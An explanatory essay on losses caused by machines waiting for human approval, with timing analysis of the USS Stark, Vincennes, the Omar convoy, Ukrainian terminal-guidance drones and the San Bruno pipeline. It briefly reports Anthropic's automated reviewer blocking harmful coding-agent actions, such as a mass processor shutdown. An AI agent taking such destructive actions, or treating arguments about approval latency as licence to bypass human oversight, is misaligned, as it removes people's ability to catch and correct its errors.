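# Harms from withholding autonomy and from waiting for human approval

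## What the terms mean and how a case is judged

Many machines that could deal with a danger by themselves must first wait for a person's approval. Missile batteries, train brakes, reactor safety systems and the AI systems that now write and run software all raise the question of when a person must approve an action and when the machine may take it alone. Approval protects people from machines that act wrongly, but sometimes people die or property burns during the wait. Engineers, accident investigators, armed forces and software companies have each developed terms for this problem that only partly match.

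The following invented example introduces the terms. A gas pipeline splits beside a factory. A small computer at the nearest valve detects the leak after one minute. It could close the valve, which takes two minutes, but the pipeline company allows only its duty operator to do that. The computer sends a request, which appears on a screen in the control room a minute later. The operator has seen several false alarms that month and telephones the site to check. At minute ten, the gas reaches the factory's boiler and explodes. The operator gives the command to close the valve at minute eleven.

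The company had put a *human in the loop*, meaning that the machine could not act until a person approved or gave the command. With a *human on the loop*, the computer would have closed the valve itself while the operator watched and could intervene to stop it. The *approval latency*, the time from the machine's request to the person's answer taking effect, was ten minutes. The *decision window*, the time in which an action could still prevent the loss, was also ten minutes, but it opened when the pipe split, a minute before the request went out. The *default action*, what the system does if nobody answers, was to leave the valve open. This is a case of *withheld autonomy*, which covers any machine that could have acted if people had not forbidden it to, switched it off or left it uninstalled. The *counterfactual*, what would have happened if the machine had been allowed to act, is that the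 valve would have shut at minute three.

If the sensor had been faulty and the pipe sound, a computer acting alone would have cut off a hospital's heating in January. This is a *delegation harm*, a loss caused by a machine acting without a person's approval. An operator who refuses nine out of ten such mistaken requests has a *catch rate* of 90 percent.

Military writing often uses the terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) equates the first with the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons, and the second with weapons whose operators can monitor and halt an attack. The terms match these categories only loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* distinguishes the categories by who selects the target, so a drone that loses its radio link and flies on to a target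 its pilot chose earlier can still count as semi-autonomous, although nobody approves the last step.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. A *permission prompt* is the agent's request for a person to approve one action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default on several plans, with the user as a fallback (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

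### Four ways a wait or an order causes a loss

Mandatory approval, the simplest of the four, means that a machine is ready to act but a rule makes it wait for a human to approve, as in the valve example. The defence company Anduril's Altius drones seem to work under such a rule. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission on their own, but an operator must decide whether to engage, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security.

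A slow *handoff*, the transfer of control from a machine to a person or back, works differently because the machine was in control and gave it up. Sherry (2025) uses the example of Air France flight 447, lost over the Atlantic in 2009. Ice intermittently blocked the airspeed sensors, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected at night in a storm, leaving the pilots with streams of error messages. The handoff was not the only problem, since the autopilot had lost the data it flew by. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft scheme for describing AI agents in banks, also locates the risk of agents that call for help in the handoff. It proposes separately recording when the person acknowledges the handoff and when the person has competent control, which is when the wait ends.

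If someone has switched the automation off, or nobody ever installed it, no request for approval goes out, so there is no approval latency to measure. Examples are a valve with a hand wheel and no motor, and a motorised valve whose automatic closer the staff disabled after too many false closures. This category is easy to apply too broadly, because in hindsight people can think of a machine that could have prevented almost any accident. A case belongs in it only if the device existed at the time and somebody could have fitted it or left it on.

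Finally, a person may override a machine that was right. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has a rule against this in its guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). Under the rule, a plant's design should let operators start a safety system but not disable one that is responding correctly to a live signal.

Ordinary human error is a separate category, though it can be hard to distinguish from overriding. An operator who has plenty of time and closes the wrong valve has made a mistake that no approval rule produced. In an override, a working machine had already chosen the right action, and the system gave a person the power to undo it. The method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses to estimate human error also separates lack of time from other causes. It calculates the chance of failure from too little time, then combines it with the chance of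 failure from causes such as poor procedures, fatigue or distraction.

Slow administration also falls outside the definition. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a Pentagon memo meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. A base may well suffer for lack of such a weapon, but the approval it is waiting for is for a purchase, and the delay would be the same for a gun that a soldier aims by hand.

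### The timing condition

Waiting for a person can prevent the loss only if every step fits inside the decision window. The times to detect the danger, notify the person, decide and act must add up to less than the window, W:

t(detect) + t(notify) + t(decide) + t(act) < W

In the invented valve example, the sum is 1 + 1 + 9 + 2 = 13 minutes, and the window is ten. If the computer closes the valve itself, notification and decision time drop to almost zero and the sum is three minutes. The operator's telephone call caused most of the delay. A faster screen would have saved at most one minute, so the factory would still have exploded.

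The same idea has other names. Sherry calls the window the "available operational time window", which runs from the triggering condition to the hazardous event. Chemical engineers use "process safety time" and allowable response time. Vestal and Falin, in *Applying Process Safety Time Concepts in Process Plant Applications*, describe both as measures of how quickly a safety system must respond.

ONR sets out the sequence in the most detail. T0 is when the plant needs its safety system, and T1 is when the operator gets an indication of that need. T3 is the last moment at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition, which the plant reaches at T4. The operator must finish acting before T3. For the valve, T3 is minute eight, because closing takes two minutes. An analyst who uses minute eight as the limit must leave those two minutes out of the sum to avoid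 counting them twice.

ONR then adds time for operators to think. For faults that develop faster than about 30 minutes, it expects safety systems to start automatically, and a plant's safety case should not normally rely on an operator's action in the first 30 minutes. ONR acknowledges that the figure is not based on a systematic study of how long operators need. It assumes that people make the most errors just after an event begins, when many alarms sound and nobody yet understands the situation. ONR accepts exceptions, such as a crane driver responding to an alarm. The driver is already at the controls, has few possible faults to consider and always responds by stopping. A safety case can therefore sometimes rely on a person to act within a short time, depending largely on how hard the fault is to diagnose.

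Regulators also start counting at different points. ONR counts its 30 minutes from when the fault is indicated to the operator, while the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association counts from the initiating event. If a fault stays hidden for ten minutes, the two starting points are ten minutes apart.

People can often act in time. In one NRC analysis of a pressurised water reactor, analysts calculated how late an operator could perform tasks such as starting a backup water supply by hand or triggering emergency cooling after a leak and still meet the safety criteria. They found that operators could act before that limit.

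A single figure for the person's time can mislead, however, because some crews are slower than others and some faults develop faster. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, therefore treat both the time required and the time available as probability distributions. What the analyst wants is the chance that the first exceeds the second. Shalabi, in *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents*, gives a simpler formula, from research on fires in nuclear plants, for the chance that a crew fails to respond in time:

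P = 1 − Φ[ln(T / T½) / σ]

T is the time left for diagnosis and decision after subtracting the time needed to act, T½ is the median crew's response time, σ measures how widely crews' response times vary, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. At the valve, eight minutes remain when the alarm appears and closing takes two, so T is six minutes. Suppose the median operator needs four minutes and σ is 0.5. P is then about 21 percent, which means the operator would respond too late in about one leak in five. A rule-maker who looked only at the typical response would have thought the arrangement safe, because the median operator has two minutes to spare.

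Some approval rules already depend on how much time there is to act. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires senior review for certain systems. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review if they intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and their personnel. The operator of such a weapon is "on the loop", supervising it, rather than "in the loop", approving each action.

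### Questions to ask of every case

Timing shows whether the person was too late. It does not show that the machine would have done better, or that the rule was a bad one. Six questions cover the ground:

- What was withheld from the machine, and by what rule?
- How long was the decision window, and how long did the person take?
- Would the machine have prevented the loss?
- Why did the rule exist?
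- Is there a comparison group?
- What would the machine have got wrong?

The rule is easy to misstate. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. A restraint that looks like law may be a manufacturer's design choice or a unit's standing procedure, in which case changing the law would not remove it. Practice can also drift from the rule. Hsu and colleagues would check approval logs for how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers accept proposals reflexively, they would reclassify the agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest.

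Whether the machine would have prevented the loss is a counterfactual question, and investigators have working standards for answering such questions. The US Air Force, in a passage that *Unfall-Analyse* quotes, defines a cause as a deficiency whose correction "would likely have prevented or mitigated" the damage. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Investigation report terminology* defines a contributing factor as one without which the accident would probably not have happened, or would probably have been less serious, where "probable" means 66 percent or more. A factor that fails this test may still have contributed, since the evidence is often too limited to decide.

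Under the ATSB's definition, a factor also counts as contributing if, without it, *another contributing factor* would probably not have existed. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* calls this the link-by-link approach, which the bureau chose because its purpose is to improve future safety. But the overall probability falls with each link. If a missing approval probably kept a valve open, and the open valve probably caused the explosion, each at 66 percent, the chance that both hold is only about 44 percent. Anyone claiming that a wait killed people therefore needs to test directly whether the deaths depended on the wait. For a valve, that means asking how much gas was already in the pipe and how much burned before any closure could have mattered. The 2010 pipeline explosion at San Bruno, California, raised both questions. Some safety researchers distrust "but for"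 reasoning altogether because it can lead investigators to reduce a complex event to a single chain of causes.

A rule usually has a reason, and that reason may still hold. Just Security lists hacking, unintended engagements and unforeseen interactions with their surroundings among the weaknesses of autonomous weapons. In the invented pipeline case, the rule existed because of the hospital. If the company had once closed that valve by mistake and a patient had died, the rule would look less foolish than it does now that the factory has been destroyed.

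A comparison group helps when a single case doesn't provide enough evidence. Ten years of records from similar pipelines, some with automatic valves and some without, would be more informative than even the closest study of one explosion, provided the two groups carried similar risks. The records would also include the times automatic valves closed when they shouldn't have. Those closures matter because an approval step is worth having only if it prevents more harm than the wait causes.

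### The waits that nobody investigates

Accident files are a poor source of evidence on that balance because of selection bias. Whether anyone hears of a case depends on how it ended. The ATSB defines an accident by its adverse consequences. It can record events that "saved the day", but it does so as an "other finding" when investigating something that went wrong or nearly did. When an operator quietly refuses a mistaken request, there is usually nothing to investigate.

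Suppose that the computer at the valve sends 102 requests in a year, a hundred of them false. The operator refuses 90 of the false ones and wrongly approves ten. Of the two real leaks, the operator stops one in time and the other destroys the factory. The explosion leads to a long public report, while the 90 refusals are recorded only in a log, if at all. Nobody can say what the refused closures would have cost, because they never happened. A reader of the public record would conclude that requiring approval kills people, and would never learn that the operator caught 90 percent of the false requests. The report's author also knows that the fatal alarm was real, although at minute two it looked to the operator like the hundred false ones.

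There is also a bias in the other direction, because a disaster caused by a machine acting alone gets its own investigation, while thousands of correct automatic closures go unnoticed. The successes that do become public have usually been hand-picked. Anthropic lists three harmful actions that its automated reviewer blocked inside the company, including a mass shutdown of hundreds of processors in the middle of training. These examples show that the reviewer sometimes blocks harmful actions, but not how often it does so or how many it missed.

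Better evidence requires counting all the requests, including routine ones. This is easier with software than with pipelines, since a program can log each prompt and answer. But a log doesn't show which approvals were mistakes. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting mistakes to see whether reviewers catch them. The tester adds a harmless but clearly incorrect proposal to the real ones, blocks it before it can take effect, and records whether the reviewer noticed.

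## Timing the decision in military cases

Warships record their radar tracks and radio calls, so naval investigators can often time a decision to the minute. Two American disasters in the Persian Gulf show how much they can learn from this timing. In May 1987, the frigate USS Stark did not fire at an approaching Iraqi aircraft, which hit it with two missiles and killed 37 of its crew. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes fired at an approaching aircraft that turned out to be an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board.

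### USS Stark

Iran and Iraq were at war and attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. American crews patrolling there regarded Iraq as close to an ally. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, a professional association, Iraqi aircraft had flown 330 anti-shipping missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, but neither side had attacked an American warship.

The fullest record is Rear Admiral Grant Sharp's investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) released in censored form under the Freedom of Information Act. Sharp's findings give both 20:58 and 21:01 for the first radar contact, and the Naval Institute uses the earlier time. Distances are in nautical miles.

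| Time | The Iraqi aircraft | Aboard Stark |
|---|---|---|
| 20:58 | 70 miles away | Radar acquires the aircraft. The captain has gone to his cabin. |
| 21:02 | On course to pass within four miles; its radar briefly locks on to the ship | The radar operator reports the expected pass to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence. |
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | The operator asks to send a standard radio warning. The officer says "No, wait." |
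| 21:05 | 32.5 miles away; turns towards the ship | Nobody notices the turn. |
| 21:07 | 22.5 miles away; fires the first missile | A lookout sees a bright light and takes it for a vessel. The officer notices the turn and sends for the captain. |
| 21:08 | Fires the second missile | The crew sends two radio warnings and arms the launchers for chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. |
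| 21:09 | About ten miles away | A fire-control radar locks on to the aircraft. The first missile hits, and the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later. |

The request to send a warning was pending for about five minutes, during which the aircraft turned and fired. A sailor made the request and no machine's action depended on the answer, so this was not strictly a case of a human in the loop. The officer expected the aircraft to fly past, and his team was already preparing to collect data for the report it would have to file. When he sent someone to the weapons console at 21:07, the ship's second-in-command was sitting in the chair, waiting to discuss administrative matters.

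The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that fires 3,000 rounds a minute at missiles within roughly a mile of the ship, could have acted alone. In automatic mode, it opens fire by itself. In manual mode, its radar keeps tracking and should sound an alarm, but the gun does not open fire, according to officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*. In standby, the crew has not yet put the gun in either mode.

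Captain Glenn Brindel told reporters that the crew was switching the gun from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. Sharp found that the gun had stayed in standby throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet at about 20:50 without telling the officer in charge.

An Exocet, the type of missile that hit Stark, flies at about 600 miles per hour and covers a mile in six seconds. A gun with a one-mile range therefore leaves roughly six seconds for a decision, and nobody can receive a request, judge it and answer in that time. A person can, however, choose the gun's mode beforehand. On Stark, there were about ten minutes to make that choice, from the first radar contact until the missile had almost reached the ship.

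Brindel said he normally kept the gun out of automatic mode because it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. The worry was reasonable, since Patriot missile batteries did shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003. However, an industry source told the Associated Press that a crew could program the Phalanx to search only for objects moving as fast as a missile. If so, Brindel could have reduced the danger without giving up automatic fire. Pentagon officials would not discuss whether Stark's gun had trouble telling targets apart.

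No rule from above required Brindel's choice. The standing orders for the Gulf made commanders responsible for protecting their ships and included the line "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." Sharp judged that the rules were sufficient for Stark to defend itself before it was hit. Brindel's restraint came from his own practice and, in the Naval Institute's view, from a fleet that worried more about mines and political embarrassment than about Iraqi aircraft. Briefers had told the crew that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

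### Would automatic mode have saved the ship?

The ship may have blocked the gun's view of the missiles. Stark held a course of 300 degrees throughout, and the missiles came from about 270 degrees, 30 degrees to the left of the bow. The Phalanx stood near the stern, behind the ship's superstructure. The Naval Institute puts the missiles' path near the limit of the gun's field of fire, possibly along the edge of its blind zone. In *No Higher Honor*, Cox (2018), the Navy's official historian, goes further, writing that the operator's absence would not have made much difference because the gun was "masked and not ready", meaning the ship blocked its line of fire. The crew needed to turn the ship as well as change the gun's mode, but the ship never turned, as the Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* also reported.

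The gun's condition raises further doubt. It had intermittently failed a routine test, and investigators later traced the failure to a wrongly connected wire in its elevation circuitry. The fault remained when the ship sailed. The crew had last fired the gun on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, although the maintenance schedule called for a monthly calibration firing. Some of the crew wrongly believed they could fire it only in an area approved for gunnery. Brindel had not reported the gun as defective because his combat systems officer told him it would work in an emergency setting.

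None of this proves that the gun would have failed. The Naval Institute found no evidence that it was inoperable, and one of the Associated Press's anonymous sources was confident that it would have worked in automatic mode. But that source spoke five days after the attack, when the inquiry had just begun.

Detection was a separate problem. Stark carried a receiver, the SLQ-32, that should have recognised the radar signal of an incoming Exocet. Its operator had switched off the audible missile alarm because, he said later, it went off too easily and distracted him from other work. Neither of the two operators saw a missile warning on the screen. The receiver's software may also have been out of date, so the alarm might not have sounded even if it had been on. The Los Angeles Times' *Stark Skipper May Be Court-Martialed* reported, from a joint American and Iraqi investigation in Baghdad, that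 the receiver did pick up the aircraft's own radar locking on to the ship about a minute before the first impact. That was enough time to flip a switch, but probably not enough to find the missing operator and turn the ship.

In a letter quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Skipper Blames Faulty Radar*, Brindel later conceded "deficiencies in the watch" but blamed the radars and electronics, which he wrote had not worked as advertised. He had an interest in that explanation, and the Navy's board of inquiry rejected it. Even if he was right about the sensors, the crew had been tracking the aircraft for several minutes and did not need to detect a missile to start preparing.

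It is also unclear how many lives the Phalanx would have saved if it had stopped only one missile. The number would have depended on which one it stopped, and two accounts disagree about which did more harm. The Naval Institute attributes the casualties to the second missile, whose warhead exploded. Sharp's damage assessment describes the first, a dud, as more damaging because it carried burning fuel deeper into the ship.

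The best comparison with USS Stark is the destroyer USS Coontz. By the Naval Institute's account, an Iraqi Mirage came within 39 miles of Coontz three days before the attack on Stark. The crew asked the pilot to identify himself. While they waited for a reply, they turned the ship broadside so that its weapons could fire at the plane, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The Mirage never turned towards them. The House Armed Services Committee also judged that Coontz had acted properly. The Los Angeles Times's summary of the committee's report, however, places the incident several weeks before the attack.

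The crew of Coontz got ready in the time available without shooting at anyone. Whether these steps would have stopped an Exocet is unknown, since the Mirage fired none and its pilot may never have intended to approach. The same steps could have begun on Stark at 21:03. The Naval Institute believes that the tactical action officer should have sent the warning then and, when the aircraft turned at 21:05, put the gun on automatic, locked on the fire-control radar and changed course. The radar lock might have prevented the attack altogether, because the pilot could not have ignored it.

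The claim that automatic mode alone would have saved the crew does not meet the Australian investigators' standard of 66 percent. The case that the full set of steps would have saved them is much stronger, but people would have had to take nearly all of those steps. The Stark is therefore only partly a case of harm from withholding autonomy. The larger failure was that the crew had time to prepare and did not use it.

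### USS Vincennes

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy gave its commanders revised rules of engagement. It emphasised that they did not have to be shot at before responding and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. Admiral William Crowe, then the country's most senior military officer, confirmed that the attack led to the revision in a review included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988).

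On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's radar detected the airliner 47 miles away. About three minutes later, an operator picked up a military transponder signal, possibly from an aircraft still on the ground, and attributed it to the airliner. From then on the crew called the airliner an F-14 fighter.

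A minute later, Captain William Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. The superior agreed, provided Rogers warned the aircraft first. At 20 miles Rogers held off, because his ship was picking up none of the electronic signals he expected from an attacking fighter. He turned the firing key about seven minutes after the first detection, when the aircraft was nine miles away. General George Crist, who also reviewed the investigation, calculated that Rogers had known of the possible threat for about four minutes and had less than one minute for the final decision.

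In those last moments, Rogers heard that the aircraft was descending towards him, but it was climbing, and the ship's Aegis radar system recorded the climb correctly. The investigators could not fully explain the error. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, traces part of it to the track number Rogers used when he asked about the aircraft. The computer had since reassigned that number to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman, so he got an accurate answer about the wrong aircraft. Crist thought that the report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since an aircraft at that height and distance could still have attacked.

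The official investigation gives limited support to the idea that pressure to react sooner played a part. It documents the change of rules, and Crowe wrote that Rogers's decision had to be judged against recent events in the Gulf, including the attack on Stark. But nobody can show that Rogers would have held his fire under the old rules, which also allowed self-defence. He let the aircraft pass the line at which he had permission to shoot, so he did not simply fire at the first opportunity. Cox points to other causes. Rogers had a reputation for handling his ship aggressively, and he had taken it into Iranian waters against standing orders while pursuing the speedboats. Some fellow officers thought he had created the emergency himself.

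The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that it was an F-14. He pointed a missile radar at it, which a fighter pilot would probably have noticed, and saw no reaction. Because the aircraft was climbing steadily and emitting no fighter signals, he concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. Carlson was not fighting speedboats and did not have to decide whether to shoot, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it shows that it was possible to identify the aircraft correctly from the available data within the same few minutes.

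Waiting longer would have been risky. At about 380 knots, the airliner would have covered the remaining nine miles in 85 seconds, and the ship's crew would soon have seen that it was harmless. But an attacker might have fired before then, because Iran had Maverick missiles with a range of up to 13 miles.

The Vincennes shootdown was not a delegation harm, although it is sometimes told as a story about a machine that shot down an airliner. A superior officer gave conditional approval, and the captain turned the key himself. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that judgement remained a person's job. The approval step failed to catch a human mistake that a glance at the altitude readout would have exposed. Crist wrote that the officer advising Rogers on air threats had that readout in front of him and did not check it.

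### The Omar convoy

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the American war in Afghanistan, the crew of a CIA Predator drone followed a convoy they believed was carrying Mullah Omar, the leader of the Taliban. The drone carried missiles, but the crew needed approval from General Tommy Franks at Central Command in Florida to fire them. The passengers went into a building while the Americans discussed what to do, and Omar escaped.

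Accounts differ on why. Seymour Hersh reported in *The New Yorker* that month that Franks refused to fire after his military lawyer objected. Later accounts by the journalists Richard Whittle and Chris Woods gave more weight to Franks's fear that the building was a mosque and that bombing it would kill civilians. They say the Predator fired at a vehicle outside instead. This infuriated Air Force commanders in Saudi Arabia, who had been preparing to bomb the building and had not expected the shot. If they are right, poor coordination between two chains of command working on the same target did as much damage as the approval process itself.

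This was approval latency in a broad sense, although the people flying the drone were asking for permission, rather than the drone itself. It also shows that only part of a wait may be useful. Some of the time may have been spent finding out who had authority, which protects nobody. But asking whether the building was a mosque could have saved the people inside, and a faster procedure that skipped that question would have removed the reason for requiring approval.

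The argument that faster approval would have saved lives is weak at every step. The Americans believed that Omar was in the convoy but had only a drone's view of it. A missile might have hit the wrong vehicle. Had it killed him, another leader might have continued the war in much the same way. These accounts also rest largely on interviews and lack the minute-by-minute findings that Sharp compiled for Stark. They support the claim that an approval process prevented the United States from firing at a man it believed to be Omar, but they do not establish that any particular number of people died as a result.

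### Drones that finish the flight alone

According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, drones in Ukraine that steer themselves on the final approach hit their targets about 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones that a pilot steers all the way. The study also reports that a strike that used to need eight or nine drones now often needs one or two.

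A pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target on a video feed and confirms it. In one of the systems that CSIS describes, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and the drone's computer takes over the steering. A person has therefore approved the strike before the drone starts steering itself.

The improvement comes from no longer needing the radio link. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that block signals within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable target, where a pilot most needs control. Hills and buildings can also cut the signal as the drone descends. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 64 kilometres an hour moves 36 to 53 metres in that time, so the pilot is steering towards a place the truck has left. A drone that has locked on from a kilometre away avoids all three problems.

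These figures therefore measure what is lost by requiring a person to steer a drone until impact. A person approved the targets for both groups of drones, so the figures provide very little evidence about the harm from requiring that approval. CSIS did not measure the effect of letting drones choose their own targets, and its figures should not be cited as an argument for it.

The estimate is also uncertain because it comes from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the technology, though several of them agreed on the figures. CSIS does not describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the software. It also reports that highly skilled pilots achieve hit rates of 30 to 50 percent by hand, so the software's advantage over them is much smaller than the headline figure suggests. A hit can also mean landing within a "reasonable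 radius" of the target, which may damage a tank without destroying it.

The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) is more cautious, finding that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. One Ukrainian manufacturer, after almost two years of testing, called the technology "raw" and said drones had trouble following moving targets. Their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres, whereas CSIS reports an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. Footage from January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris.

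Some of this disagreement is about scale. CSIS itself reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million produced. A module can work well for the units that have it and still make little difference to the war. Both studies cover the fighting only up to the first half of 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to what drones achieved in 2026.

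The Institute also reports that both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. The pilot keeps full control until impact, and the Institute credits these drones with precise strikes on armoured equipment. If a cable can solve much of the problem without any autonomy, the main obstacle was the radio link, not human control.

However, a drone that doesn't depend on the link can continue its attack if the signal fails after lock-on, and the pilot can no longer correct it or call it off, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. No human is then in or on the loop for the last part of the flight. Some weapons may already go further. The Institute cites a Ukrainian expert's report of a Russian drone that selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's authorisation.

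### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The current version dates from January 2023, and Just Security argued in July 2026 that its definitions still needed an update.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and the people who use them must follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Most new autonomous weapons that can kill also need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary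 of defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive's exemption from senior review for weapons that intercept sudden attacks covers the defence of crewed ships as well as bases. It fits a Phalanx in automatic mode with an operator supervising it. A Ukrainian drone that flies itself to a target its pilot chose would normally count as semi-autonomous, so it would not need the review either. The directive therefore already permits fast automatic action in the two situations where this section has the strongest evidence for it. A commander who wants shorter delays should look first at local orders and habits, such as Brindel's preference for keeping the Phalanx out of automatic mode.

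### Whose loss counts

The side that wanted to strike usually describes a delay as a loss. That description clearly fits the Stark, because the ship was defending itself and its own sailors died. The Navy's report lists the dead by name and estimates the damage at about $142 million. After Vincennes, the investigators had no passenger list from Iran and could only estimate that about 290 people from six countries had died. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility for their deaths.

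An attack that comes too late is harder to classify. American accounts describe the Omar convoy as a missed opportunity and do not mention any civilians in the building who survived because Franks hesitated. The Ukrainian hit rates count successful strikes but not misidentified targets or people nearby, so a higher hit rate on the wrong targets would look like an improvement.

A faster strike might protect the attacker's own people, and a slower one might spare bystanders, so a fair count would include both groups. Whether to include enemy soldiers is less clear. The laws of war allow an army to kill them, so it will not treat their survival as a benefit of delay, but someone comparing total deaths would have to include them. Anyone who gives a figure for the harm from a delayed strike should therefore say which of these groups it covers. For the Stark, the count should also include the pilots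 and passengers who would have been at risk if every American warship in the Gulf had kept its guns on automatic. Brindel said he was worried about this group, but nobody has estimated its size.

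## Testing whether faster action would have helped in industrial accidents

People disagree about how many of the deaths and how much of the damage anyone could still have prevented once an industrial accident had begun. The pipeline explosion at San Bruno, California, is a good case for studying this question because investigators timed the response and both sides put their reasons in writing.

### San Bruno

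At 6:11 p.m. on 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline burst under a residential street in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco, and the gas caught fire. Eight people died, and the fire destroyed 38 homes and damaged 70. The pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), took 95 minutes to stop the flow because two mechanics had to drive to the valves on either side of the break and close them by hand.

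The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated the explosion, attributes it in *Safety Recommendation* (2011) to a badly welded section of pipe that PG&E installed in 1956 and never identified as defective. The pipe gave way when poorly planned electrical work at a distant terminal raised the pressure. The NTSB separately lists the lack of automatic or remote-control valves and PG&E's slow emergency response as factors that contributed to the severity of the accident.

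An automatic shutoff valve closes by itself when the pressure or flow in the pipe changes suddenly. A remote-control valve needs someone in the control room to send the command, but nobody has to drive to it. Both kinds were available in 2010, so San Bruno counts as a case of withheld autonomy. PG&E already had an automatic valve on a smaller line branching off the one that burst, because the branch crossed the San Andreas fault.

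Reaching and closing both valves took the mechanics only 40 of the 95 minutes. They had reported to a company yard on their own initiative 24 minutes after the rupture and stayed there for 31 minutes, which the NTSB considered unnecessary. In the control room, one operator knew within seven minutes that the main line had broken, but 44 minutes after the rupture a colleague still believed that the break was in a smaller distribution line. Pressure sensors were few and far apart, and the electrical failure at the terminal was filling the screens with false readings.

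ABC7 reported that PG&E's manager of gas system operations testified that his staff took about 15 minutes to work out what had happened and would have needed about 15 more to close remote or automatic valves. KPCC's *NTSB hearing focuses on remote shut-off valves* reports that the company estimated 20 minutes in total for a remote valve. Both estimates may be too low, given how long the control room remained confused.

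An automatic valve closes in response to a pressure drop, without anyone having to diagnose the break. At a station downstream of the break, the pressure fell from 386 to 200 pounds per square inch in three minutes, which the NTSB judged more than enough to trigger such a valve. The NTSB had no direct reading from the upstream side, but inferred from the branch line that a valve there would probably have closed too.

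| Type of valve | Gas supply stops after | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-operated | 95 minutes | What happened |
| Remote-control | 20 to 30 minutes | Testimony by PG&E staff |
| Automatic | Several minutes | Pressure records and typical closing times |

### What faster valves could have saved

PG&E had considered such valves four years earlier and decided against them. A company memo of June 2006 concluded that they would have "little or no effect on increasing human safety or protecting properties". It cited research that found most of the damage from a rupture occurs within 30 seconds. Chih-Hung Lee, the engineer who wrote the memo, told the NTSB hearing that he had considered only industry studies. An investigator then had him read aloud a federal report's finding that disruption in a populated area would be directly proportional to the duration of the fire.

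The 30-second figure has a physical basis. *Studies for the Requirements of Automatic and Remotely Controlled Shutoff Valves* (Rose, Oland and colleagues, 2012) analyses what happens when a pipe breaks completely and the gas ignites at once. The blast and flying fragments come first, followed by a fireball that typically lasts 30 seconds or less. Valves take several minutes to close, so they cannot reduce any of this harm, and the memo was right about the fireball. But it was wrong to dismiss the jet of burning gas that follows, which continues for as long as gas escapes. The study treats the jet's heat as the dominant hazard.

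After the accident, the Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA), which represents pipeline companies, repeated the memo's argument. INGAA (2012) cited the government study as evidence that most of the harm to people comes in the first few seconds. But in the passage it quoted, the researchers said only that valves cannot reduce blast effects and that they had therefore left those effects out. They did not estimate what share of the harm the blast causes.

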